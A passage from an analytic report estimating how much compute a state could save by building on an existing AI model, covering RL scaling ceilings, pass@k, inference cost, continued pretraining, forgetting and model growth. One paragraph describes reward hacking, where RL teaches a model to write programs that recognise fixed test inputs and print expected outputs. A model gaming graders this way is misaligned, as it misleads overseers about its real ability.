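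The comparison with starting from scratch also assumes that a new project would have to repeat the experiments, but a latecomer might skip many of them by reading published research, studying how the leading models behave, or training on those models' answers. If a state could skip the 9 units of experiments even when starting from random weights, the checkpoint doesn't save that compute.

Denain and Wu looked for this effect in their figures. A company behind the frontier should be able to spend a larger share of its R&D compute on final runs, and MiniMax does have the highest share of the three companies. Anthropic says that MiniMax also extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, which would have given it extensive access to another company's work. But Z.ai, which is also behind the frontier, has a share close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few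 to settle the matter, and both of the other companies' shares fall well within the range for MiniMax when its video models are excluded. An analyst should calculate the saving with and without E. The ability to copy others' methods makes a state faster on either route, but it lowers the value of the state's checkpoint.

### What old training is worth on new data

The formula P / (P + Q) counts every FLOP of the old pretraining in full. This is reasonable if the state wants more of what the model already does, but pretraining on web text may contribute much less if the model has to learn unfamiliar material, such as chemical plant records or an unusual programming language.

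*Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (Zhou, Diao et al., 2026) proposes measuring the compute an existing model saves by its "equivalent pre-training compute". This is the compute needed to train a model from random weights, on the new data alone, until it predicts that data as well as the existing checkpoint already does.

The calculation starts from the usual relation between compute and loss, the average error in predicting the next token:

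L(C) = L₀ + α × C^(−γ)

Here C is the compute, L₀ is the loss that remains however long training continues, and α and γ are constants that researchers fit to a set of training runs. Loss falls quickly at first and then more slowly. To value a checkpoint, the researchers measure its loss on the new data, L_init, and solve the equation for C:

equivalent compute = (α / (L_init − L₀))^(1/γ)

One of the models they tested has 8 billion parameters and was pretrained on 6 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, its pretraining took 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10¹²), or about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Its loss on the new data was 2.08, which the equation converts to an equivalent compute of 7.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/400 of the pretraining compute.

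Zhou and colleagues then trained the model on 55 billion tokens of the new data, which took 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The checkpoint supplied 99 percent of the total compute if all the original pretraining counts, but 25 percent if only the equivalent compute counts.

The figure of one in 400 is hard to explain by differences between the new data and the old alone. The new data were 82 percent general web text, with the rest split between mathematics and computer code, and a model pretrained on 6 trillion tokens has almost certainly seen a great deal of similar material. Part of the discount must have another cause. One possible cause is that the model is heavily overtrained. It was trained on 750 tokens per parameter, when about 20 would be compute-optimal, so much of its pretraining reduced the loss only slightly. Error in the fitted equation is another possible cause.

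There is plenty of room for such error. The researchers fitted the equation to small proxy models with 100 million and 500 million parameters. The 18 proxy runs behind the search used 8.15 × 10²⁰ FLOP in total, an average of 4.5 × 10¹⁹ each. The value for the 8-billion-parameter model is about 15 times that average, so it is accurate only if the curve holds well beyond the typical run. Running the equation backwards also magnifies small errors. If γ is 0.1 (an illustrative value), overestimating the gap between L_init and L₀ by 10 percent cuts the equivalent compute by 61 percent.

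The second model uses about 3 billion parameters per token and had been trained on 5 trillion tokens. Its equivalent compute was 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 1/75 of its original pretraining compute. Two checkpoints with broadly similar training histories therefore give compute savings that differ more than fivefold on the same data.

The paper's test doesn't establish the value either. Zhou and colleagues developed the measure to choose two settings for continued pretraining: the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, and the batch size, which is how much text the model processes before each adjustment. They compared their settings with those they would have chosen by counting the old pretraining in full. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the average benchmark score was 51.3 with their measure and 51.1 with the full count. For the other model, the scores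 were 56.9 and 56.8. Ignoring the old pretraining altogether lowered the scores more, by 0.9 and 1.7 points. The old training clearly counts for something, but the test can't show how much, because a 400-fold change in the value assigned to that training moves the score by 0.2 points.

Zhou and colleagues warn that the constants may need refitting for models above 70 billion parameters, and that an unusually narrow subject may need its own constants. The measure is also difficult to use for breakout estimates, because it reflects how well the checkpoint predicts the new data before any further training, not how fast it will learn from them. A 500-million-parameter model may lack the room to improve that an 8-billion-parameter model with the same loss has. The measure hardly applies to RL, because succeeding at a task isn't the same as predicting text about it.

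The idea behind the measure is still useful. Let P be the compute used to train the old model, v the fraction of it that counts towards the target, and T the compute needed to reach the target from scratch. Starting from the checkpoint then saves a fraction vP / T of the target's compute. If the target needs twice the compute of the old model, the saving is 50 percent when v is 1, 25 percent when v is 1/2, and 0.125 percent when v is 1/400. An analyst could reasonably set v near 1 for training on general text and lower for specialised material, but the proxy model results don't justify a value as low as 1/400.

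With an open-weight model, the analyst can avoid guessing v. Engineers can train the checkpoint on the new data for a few billion tokens, measure how quickly it improves, and extrapolate to the target to estimate Q directly. For a closed model, only the company, or a government that already has the weights, can run this trial.

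## How far reinforcement learning can take an existing model

The formula P / (P + Q) applies only if some amount of further training, Q, will reach the target. For RL there may be no such amount, because a model's score can level off below the target, after which more chips hardly help. Where it levels off depends on the base model, the training tasks and how the engineers run the training.

### One training step

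*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) describes a typical setup. At each step, the software picks 48 mathematics problems and the model attempts each one 16 times, for 768 attempts in total. An attempt can contain about 12,000 tokens of reasoning and 2,000 of solution. A program compares the final answer with the known one and scores the attempt +1 if right and −1 if wrong.

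The software then compares each attempt with the other 15 on the same problem. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average score is −0.5, so a right attempt is 1.5 above average and a wrong one is 0.5 below. These differences, called advantages, determine how strongly each attempt affects the weights. The software limits the size of each change so that a few lucky attempts can't distort the model. The updated model then attempts the next 48 problems. In a standard run, 64 of the 80 chips generated attempts and 16 updated the weights.

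If all 16 attempts at a problem are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has only a 1.6 percent chance of a success among 16, so it will almost never learn from that problem. RL also teaches the model little from each success, because thousands of tokens share one score, whereas pretraining corrects the model at every token. As a result, the useless steps in a right solution become more probable along with the useful ones.

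### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips to study what happens when such steps continue for a long time. They mainly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, and held back 1,000 of the problems to measure progress. They compared methods in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours and combined the best methods into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then reversed its ingredients one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each, to see which mattered. The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours.

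The share of held-back problems that the model solved followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling, the score the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

For the longest run, A was 0.645, B was 1.7 and C_mid was about 10,900 GPU-hours, so the model made half of its possible gain in about that time. It had made 93 percent of the possible gain by 50,000 hours, and the next 50,000 added less than 5 percent. Khatri and colleagues had fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and the second half followed it closely.

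The choice of curve strongly affects a forecast. A power law, the usual curve for pretraining, was fitted to the same first half and predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the model levelled off at about 65 percent. An analyst who used the power law would have concluded that enough compute could reach any target on this test.

Some training choices raise a model's performance ceiling, while others only help it reach the same ceiling sooner. In an early version of the recipe, calculating the model's last layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Changing how the software averages errors or scales advantages mostly affected how quickly the model reached its ceiling. These effects can change with the rest of the recipe. In the finished version, reversing any one ingredient left the ceiling about the same, within the 0.02 margin of error.

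| 8-billion-parameter model unless stated | Ceiling | GPU-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL run | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Longer attempts (32,000 tokens) | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Larger base model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Longer attempts and larger batches both raise the ceiling, but the model takes more than four times as long to make half of its gain, so they look worse than the standard run in short trials. A state in a hurry could easily choose the method that is ahead after a week and end up with the lower ceiling. It could also mistake a poor method for a poor base model, since a rounding error in one layer lowered performance by nine points.

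Changing the base model helped more than either. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta that uses 17 billion parameters per token, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much RL compute. According to the fitted curves, no amount of RL with these methods would have brought the smaller model to Scout's ceiling. This compares only one pair of models, which differ in more than size. The ceilings also apply to one set of training problems, so new problems could raise them. But on this evidence, developers can't rely on RL to make up for a weaker base model.

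### Scaling laws from 2026

Khatri and colleagues left open how the amount of pretraining affects what RL can add. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this with chess, where pretraining is cheap enough to repeat many times. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning about moves, and then used RL on puzzles. A model earned a point only if it found every move of the solution. The results fit a joint law:

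score after RL = f(pretraining loss) + g(model size, pretraining tokens) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

C_RL is the RL compute and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The first term is the score at the reference amount, and it depends only on how well the base model predicts its pretraining data. The second term is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and this gain was larger for models with more pretraining. A better base model therefore scores higher after the same amount of RL and improves faster as RL compute increases.

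RL did not erase the differences between base models. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and the score after RL strengthened from 0.93 with the least RL compute to 0.99 with the most. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model they trained on mathematical text and tested at 14 points between 10 and 200 billion tokens.

They also estimated how to divide a compute budget between pretraining and RL. With little compute, nearly all of it should go into pretraining, because RL on a weak base achieves little. As the budget grows, RL should get a larger share, about 20 percent for a model with 50 million parameters and 28 percent for one with 680 million. In the last section's terms, Q would be between a quarter and two-fifths of P. If something like this held at the frontier, RL would help a state most when the model's developer had done little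 of it. A state with a checkpoint that already had as much RL as pretraining might do better to improve the base. The percentages themselves shouldn't be applied to frontier models, though, because the experiments used at most about 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, less than a thousandth of what the larger Thomson model used.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested how far ahead such curves can predict. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B for 200 steps, fitted both an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and then continued training to step 350, nearly double the compute. The two fits were often almost identical over the first 200 steps, but after that the version trained only on mathematics kept closer to the straight line, while a version also trained on programming levelled off as the S-curve predicted. A short run may therefore not reveal whether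 a ceiling is near. Predictions up to twice the compute were reliable for mathematics and for average scores, but less so for programming and planning.

Google DeepMind's *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) got further with agents that play video games, which aren't language models. It used small runs to predict the best settings at ten times the compute, and then to plan a run at a hundred times the compute, which set a record in the game Craftax. The average game score couldn't be extrapolated from small runs to large ones, but a rating based on how often one agent outscored another could. In Craftax, the best model size didn't grow steadily with compute, and the paper argues from this that not every environment has a scaling law. A state that wants a model for weapons design or AI research therefore can't assume that a scaling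 curve from mathematics competitions will apply.

### Does RL create ability or sharpen it?

Reinforcement learning (RL) may only make a model more reliable at what it can already sometimes do. If so, the base model's best attempts would show in advance how far RL could take it.

The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model has a 5 percent chance of solving either of two problems on each attempt. After RL, it solves the first problem 60 percent of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen from 5 to 30 percent, but its pass@100 has fallen from 99.4 to 50 percent. RL has made the model much better on the first try but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

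In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared RL-trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models were ahead on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its RL-trained version at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in another test, and for 24 of them found at least one solution with sound reasoning. They concluded that current RL methods are limited by the base model's abilities, whereas distillation can add new reasoning from a stronger teacher model.

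Supporters of RL can answer that those models had too little training. In May 2025 Liu and colleagues reported on ProRL, a much longer run. According to Khatri and colleagues, Liu's team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks, and it found solution strategies that the base model lacked. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports the team's claim that long RL can make some problems solvable that the base model didn't solve even with extensive sampling.

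In these experiments, nobody knew exactly what data the base models had been pretrained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, removed that uncertainty by training small models only on arithmetic word problems generated for the study. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. RL never improved pass@128 on those problems, but it improved pass@128 on longer ones by up to 42 percent, as long as the model was trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve. RL on much harder problems didn't work, because the model had almost no successes to learn from.

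In a second experiment, the same arithmetic appeared in an unfamiliar setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. RL failed to carry the skill over if the new setting had made up 0.1 percent or less of the pretraining data. When it had made up 1 percent, all of it very simple problems, RL extended the skill to problems with 20 operations. RL could combine skills in ways the base model hadn't, but only if the base model already had some trace of each skill.

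Cheng and colleagues found both effects in ordinary language models. RL usually raised the score on the first attempt and lowered it at 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task where the base model rarely succeeded, Qwen's score rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent on the first attempt and from 34 to 51 percent at 1,024 attempts. After RL, the model used fewer methods per question (2.66 on average, down from 3.24), but 12.7 percent of its answers used a method absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the base model couldn't have used that method.

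The chess experiments suggest why the results are mixed. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5 percent probability into the top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. After RL, the models considered more alternatives but did not look further ahead, and they still had trouble with lines of more than five moves.

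So the two sides mostly tested different kinds of problems. In heavily covered subjects, RL sharpens what the model can already do, and just beyond them it can extend the model's abilities. The difference matters less for a breakout estimate than the debate suggests, because sharpening can produce abilities that a government would count as new. If a task has ten steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right half the time completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. If RL raises its reliability to 95 percent per step, it completes the task 60 percent of the time, which makes it practically useful for the task even though no single step is new.

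The base model still limits what RL can achieve when it lacks the relevant knowledge altogether. If it has never seen anything about a certain industrial process, it will rarely if ever produce a correct attempt for RL to reward.

### Longer answers and the cost of running the model

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in October 2025 that RL's gains are real but come mostly from longer answers. These add to the cost of every run, on top of the one-off cost of training. He compared an Anthropic reasoning model with the earlier model he assumed it was built on. On hard mathematics questions, RL raised the score by 6 percentage points with answers of the same length. It also taught the model to give answers up to 30 times as long, which added another 28 points.

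Ord also argued that RL uses compute inefficiently. OpenAI's o1 announcement included two charts of scores on a mathematics competition. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from roughly 20 to 80 percent, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute would take 10,000 times more RL compute. He thought RL's compute needs had seemed small only because companies started with so little RL.

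Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that RL makes new tasks possible largely by letting the model use longer outputs, and that more inference is often the cheaper option for tasks the model can already do. But it doubts that the cost is permanent, and it doubts the figure of 10,000. The price of a given level of capability has been falling very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at around a third of the cost.

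Ord's 10,000 figure comes from slopes he read off a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Better methods can also steepen the curve. Epoch AI points out that ScaleRL's slope is more than twice that of an older method on comparable tests, though at far lower compute than OpenAI uses.

The figure of 10,000 is too uncertain to use in an estimate, but Ord is right about the starting point. R1-Zero's RL took 101,000 GPU-hours, so DeepSeek could have done ten times as much with less than two-fifths of the GPU-hours it used to pretrain V3. If a company's RL already uses as much compute as its pretraining, the same tenfold increase would take as much compute as ten pretraining runs. The more RL the company has already done, the more the government has to add for the next gain.

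ScaleRL's results also support Ord's other claim, that the gains depend on the length of the model's attempts. Longer attempts were one of the few changes that raised the performance ceiling, but they slowed training.

A state that builds on an existing model can therefore use less compute for training but more for inference. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and handles a million tasks a day would need 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day for answers of 1,000 tokens. With answers 30 times as long, it would need 6 × 10²¹ FLOP a day, and in about 23 days it would use as much compute as the larger Thomson model's second RL stage. The state might need the same chips for further training.

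Falling prices help a state only a little during a breakout. Prices fall five- to tenfold a year, which would cut the state's costs by a factor of two or three in six months, and only if its engineers make the improvements themselves or can copy them. Epoch AI also warns that the trend may look faster on benchmarks than it is in general use.

A state that needs only one weapon design or a few hundred research results, rather than a million answers a day, could skip the last round of RL and let the model work longer on each problem. This works only if the model can already solve the problem some of the time and the state can recognise a correct answer. An analyst who looks only for a large training run would miss a state using this method.

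### Tasks, graders and models that cheat

Mathematics and programming dominate RL research largely because a program can score the answers, which it can't do in the same way for a military plan or a proposed experiment.

Other ways to score a model's attempts take more compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) treats the quality of scoring as one of the things a developer can allocate compute to. Scoring the final result takes little compute but gives the model little guidance. Rules that score intermediate steps give more guidance. A second model can grade the reasoning itself, but running it on those attempts adds to the compute needed for inference.

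For the most ambitious target, a system that can do AI research, scoring could take more compute than everything else. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that engineers can judge a research idea only by training a small model for 100 GPU-hours. Scoring 100,000 attempts, far fewer than the 5.3 million R1-Zero made, would then take 10 million GPU-hours, nearly four times V3's pretraining. A developer would look for tests that need less compute, but such tests are easier to cheat.

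Tasks also lose most of their training value once the model can reliably solve them. Khatri and colleagues went through the same problems several times and dropped each one once the model solved it at least 90 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues recommend retesting tasks as the model improves, since some that were too hard become useful. For practical work, the training environment may have to include a copy of a company's software, which engineers reset after every attempt.

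RL with a flawed grader can teach a model to exploit the grader instead of getting better at the task, which is called reward hacking. For example, if the grader runs a program against five fixed tests, a program that recognises the five inputs and prints the expected outputs gets full marks. RL then makes the model more likely to write such programs. The training score keeps rising, and the curve fitted to it looks healthy, but the model gets no better at programming.

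A milder form occurs when the model reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues read an RL-trained model's solutions to six of the hardest competition problems it had solved, and found valid reasoning in only four. Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem by basing 80 percent of the reward on the steps and 20 percent on the answer, and scores on their harder problems rose by 4 to 5 percent. They could reward the steps because they had generated the problems and knew every correct step, which is rarely possible with real work.

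Even with good graders, a model's gains on the practice tasks may not carry over to other tasks. Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen and Google's Gemma the same mathematics training. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. A state that wants a generally capable system has to build tasks and graders in many subjects, or accept that its model will be at the frontier in only a few.

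### A checklist for a given target and base model

Anyone can run these checks on an open-weight model. For a closed model, an outside analyst has to estimate the answers from public results or similar models.

1. Does the base model ever succeed? Have it attempt a sample of the target tasks about 1,000 times each. If it never solves a task, its success rate is probably below 0.3 percent, and fewer than one group of 16 attempts in 20 would contain a success. RL needs easier versions of that task to start with.

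2. Does it have the component skills? Test the facts and simple steps that the failed tasks require. If these are missing, the model probably needs continued pretraining or distillation before RL.

3. Which checkpoint improves most? Run a short trial of RL on several, because the ranking can change. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), the strongest of the conventionally prepared starting models on a set of logic puzzles didn't give the best result after RL.

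4. Is the target below the ceiling? Fit both an S-curve and a straight line to the trial. If they disagree about the target, continue the trial, and treat any forecast beyond about twice the compute used so far as a guess.

5. Is the method or the base holding the model back? Before giving up on a base, try longer attempts, larger batches and more precise arithmetic. If a larger base does better with much less RL, switch to it.

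6. Can the state score the target task itself? If it can score only a substitute, have experts read a sample of the highest-scoring attempts and test the model on real tasks it hasn't practised. Include subjects outside the training, in case it has got worse at them.

7. Can the state afford to use the result? Multiply the tokens per task by the number of tasks and by 2 FLOP per parameter, then compare the total with the chips left over after training. A model that passes the test with a million tokens per answer may be within reach of the training budget and still be too expensive to use at the scale the state has in mind.

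## How far continued pretraining can take an existing model

Continued pretraining can give a model knowledge it lacks altogether, which RL rarely can. The model learns directly from text such as plant manuals or patents, without first having to succeed at a task. Continued pretraining can also bring the model up to date or fill gaps left by its original training data.

Engineers also use continued pretraining to lengthen the text a model can handle. A model pretrained on passages of 4,000 tokens hasn't learned to use a detail that appeared 100,000 tokens earlier, so they continue training it on longer documents. This helps with later RL, since longer attempts raised the ceiling on performance in the ScaleRL experiments. It can also take little compute, as with DeepSeek's V3, where it used about 4 percent of the total chip time.

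Teaching a model a large new subject takes more compute. How much more depends on how much a heavily trained model still improves with each additional token.

### Resuming a finished run

Engineers usually lower the learning rate at the end of pretraining, so the final updates to the model's weights are small. To teach the finished model something new, they usually raise the rate again. The larger updates disturb weights that had settled, so the loss rises at first and then falls.

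Staying at the low rate avoids this disturbance, but the model learns less. In *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, Liew and Kato (2025) tried both methods when they continued training a 100-million-parameter model on computer code, and the low rate gave the worse result.

If the company has kept a checkpoint from before the final lowering of the learning rate, engineers can start there instead. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) compares models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters pretrained with and without this lowering. Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model without it scored 0.8 points below the best of the others. After fine-tuning, it scored 1.1 points above them. A state that chose its starting point by benchmark scores before fine-tuning would have picked the checkpoint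 that performed worse afterward. The gain is small, though, and a state that only downloads a published model may not have access to the earlier checkpoint.

### Forgetting

New training changes the same weights that store what the model already knows. Suppose engineers continue training a model on nothing but Python. The training adjusts the weights to predict Python better, without protecting the model's French. Many weights contribute to both, so the model gets worse at French. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, though the model often loses only part of the old ability.

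A lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, reduces forgetting. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters each at several learning rates. Among versions that had learned the new material equally well, those trained at higher rates had lost more of their general ability. Engineers therefore face a trade-off, because a high rate helps a model absorb a large new subject but also makes it lose more of what it already knew.

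The usual remedy is replay, mixing some of the original data into the new. Each batch then contains some French along with the Python, and the adjustments have to work for both. In one of Liew and Kato's tests, original data made up 25 percent of the text in the second round of training. At that ratio, training on 100 billion new tokens requires 133 billion tokens in total, so replay adds a third to the compute. A state without the original data would have to substitute similar text.

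Engineers can also switch gradually from one kind of training to the next. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares an abrupt switch from pretraining to instruction tuning (fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses) with a gradual one and with constant replay. Both alternatives reduced the damage to heavily trained models, which still learned the new task well. Some of the forgetting therefore comes from the abrupt switch, which a state can avoid.

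### What a long first training does to the second

Liew and Kato measured how the length of the first training affects the gains from the second. They carried out more than 450 runs on models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters. They pretrained each model on general web text, only about 0.3 percent of which was mathematics or code, and saved checkpoints along the way. From these checkpoints they continued training on code or mathematics, or enlarged the model and trained it on more web text. The final loss fits this law:

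L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

L is the loss on the second stage's data, D₁ is the number of tokens in the first training, and D₂ is the number in the second. E is the loss that no amount of training removes. A and the three alphas are positive constants whose values differ between code, mathematics and enlarged models. As D₁ grows, the D₁ factor shrinks, so a longer first training gives the model a better start. But the exponent on D₂ also moves towards zero, so the model gains less from each second-stage token.

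The law's new term, α₃, links the two stages. Without it, the law's error in predicting held-out results was a third larger for code and nearly three times as large for models that Liew and Kato had doubled in size by copying their layers.

For code, the fit across all model sizes gives A = 15.062, α₁ = 0.048, α₂ = 0.126 and α₃ = 0.001. Its model-size term doesn't depend on the number of tokens and can be left out here. If the first training used 10 billion tokens, which has a natural logarithm of 23.0, the exponent on D₂ is −0.126 + 0.001 × 23.0 = −0.103. Using ten times as many code tokens then cuts the reducible loss (the part that more tokens can remove) by 21 percent, since 10^(−0.103) = 0.79. The table compares this with a longer first training and with models doubled in size.

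| Second stage | Tokens in first training | Reducible loss after 10 billion further tokens | After 100 billion further tokens | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, same size | 10 billion | 0.466 | 0.367 | 21.1% |
| Code, same size | 100 billion | 0.440 | 0.349 | 20.7% |
| Web text, doubled size | 10 billion | 1.427 | 1.272 | 10.9% |
| Web text, doubled size | 100 billion | 1.369 | 1.240 | 9.4% |

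In both cases, the longer first training gives a lower loss and a smaller percentage cut, though for code the difference in the cut is tiny. If the law held up to V3's 14.8 trillion tokens, ten times as much code would still cut the reducible loss by about 20 percent, while the cut from doubling the model would fall to about 6 percent. The paper's title suggests that continued pretraining runs out of gains much sooner than these coefficients imply.

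The experiments support the direction of the effect much better than its size. The published coefficients have only three decimal places, so α₃ is imprecise. For one doubled model, the coefficients give a total loss of 1.99, while Liew and Kato measured 2.20, so the table is useful for comparing rows but not for predicting a loss. A separate fit to the 100-million-parameter model put α₃ for code at 0.004, four times the value in the table.

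Liew and Kato also don't know what causes the effect. Models with a longer first training had larger gradients (the corrections the software calculates at each step) when the second stage began, which suggests they are harder to adjust. Weight size and the variability of the training loss showed no clear pattern. Neither replay nor starting from a checkpoint saved before the final lowering of the learning rate removed the effect.

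### Enlarging a model

If a model is too small for the target, engineers can use its weights to build a larger network and continue training, which is called model growth. The simplest method is stacking, which puts a second copy of all the layers on top of the first, so a 26-layer model becomes a 52-layer one. Engineers can also widen each layer by duplicating its units and halving their output weights. The wider model initially gives the same answers as the old one, then learns to use the extra units with further training.

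Liew and Kato stacked a 0.5-billion-parameter model to make one with 1 billion parameters, and compared it with a model of the same size trained from random weights. With few training tokens, the enlarged model did better no matter how long the smaller model had been trained. With more tokens, its progress slowed, and the model trained from scratch eventually overtook it. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the smaller model, which is appropriate for a state that already has that model and only needs to know how much compute the remaining training takes.

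The law also predicts that a model grown from a lightly trained base should eventually overtake one grown from a heavily trained base, because a long first training reduces the gain from every later token. Liew and Kato couldn't confirm this. They doubled a 15-million-parameter model and trained it on up to 27.7 billion further tokens. The version with the shortest first training ended with a loss of 3.056 and the version with the longest ended with 3.054, a difference smaller than the random variation between runs of about 0.006. When they doubled the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the most heavily trained base was still ahead after 258 billion further tokens. A state therefore has no good reason to reject a checkpoint just because it has had more training.

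Liew and Kato extrapolate from the comparison with training from scratch to estimate when growth by stacking stops being worthwhile. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the threshold is 13 trillion tokens. If engineers pretrained the model on that many tokens, doubled its size and trained it on another 13 trillion, it would only match a model of the doubled size trained from scratch on 13 trillion, so the first training would have saved nothing. Companies do train on this many tokens, but the estimate assumes that the law holds for models a hundred times larger than any in the experiments.

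A larger experiment gave a more favourable result. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sunk Costs*, pretrained a 17-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on about 600 billion tokens. They doubled its layers and trained it on 300 billion more, then doubled its experts (the parts of the network that each process some of the tokens) and trained it on another 100 billion. The final model had 70 billion parameters. Its average benchmark score was 64.2, which was 10.6 percent higher than that of a model trained from scratch with the same additional compute.

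They also grew a model from 3 billion to 6 billion parameters, starting from each of 12 checkpoints and using the same amount of additional compute each time. The final score was 42.1 from the earliest checkpoint and 49.0 from the second-latest, compared with 38.8 for training from scratch. When the compute used to train the small model was included, the two approaches performed about equally. Growing a model therefore mainly benefits those who already have the small one.

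The two papers can both be right. Liew and Kato also found that growth was ahead at first, and Wang and colleagues may have stopped before a model trained from scratch could catch up. Wang and colleagues also used a different method, placing a copy of each layer directly after the original instead of stacking. This worked better for well-trained models, probably because stacking feeds the output of the last layer into a copy of the first, a mismatch that training has to repair. A better method may delay when training from scratch overtakes growth, but nobody has shown that it prevents this.

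A head start also shrinks when engineers cut a model down, which a state might do if it couldn't afford to run the full model. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, removed half the parameters from 8-billion-parameter models, then trained the smaller models on 10 billion to 500 billion tokens. Models that had lost whole layers or channels stayed ahead of same-size models trained from scratch on the same number of tokens, but their lead narrowed as training continued.

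### When more pretraining makes a model harder to adapt

Longer pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a series of checkpoints from OLMo-1B, a model with published intermediate versions. The base model kept improving throughout pretraining. But after instruction tuning, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining scored up to 3 percent lower on following instructions than the one with 2.3 trillion, and 2 percent lower on science questions. It did about as well as a checkpoint with 1.5 trillion, so the second half of pretraining brought no net gain after instruction tuning.

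To find out why, Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added random noise of the same strength to their weights. The longer the pretraining, the more damage the noise did. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, and beyond some point the extra damage outweighs the knowledge gained from longer pretraining. Smaller fine-tuning steps can delay that point, but the model may then fail to learn the new task well. Springer and colleagues didn't test RL.

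Rofin and colleagues trace much of the fragility to the final lowering of the learning rate. Small steps let the weights settle in a region where the loss rises steeply if they move, so a later adjustment of the same size does more harm. Yano and colleagues' results support this explanation. If it is right, a state could avoid part of the problem by starting from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate was lowered, and still keep most of the pretraining.

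Other settings in the original run matter too. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that models pretrained with stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, gained more from later training. Some of these models performed worse than the others before fine-tuning but better afterwards. As with RL, this is a reason to choose between checkpoints by running a short training trial of each.

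A model can also become worse at learning new material, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens each time, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. At intervals, the study measured how quickly a copy of each model learned Vietnamese, a ninth language. At first the larger models learned Vietnamese faster as they gained experience of other languages, but every model eventually became slower. Three of the smaller models also slowed when trained on all eight languages mixed together, as in ordinary pretraining.

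Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues regard Springer's result as another case of lost plasticity. Rofin and colleagues see almost the reverse, a model that learns new things readily but forgets old ones too easily. If Rofin and colleagues are right, gentler steps and replay would help, whereas a model that has lost plasticity may need stronger measures, such as resetting some of its weights.

### Does this apply at frontier scale?

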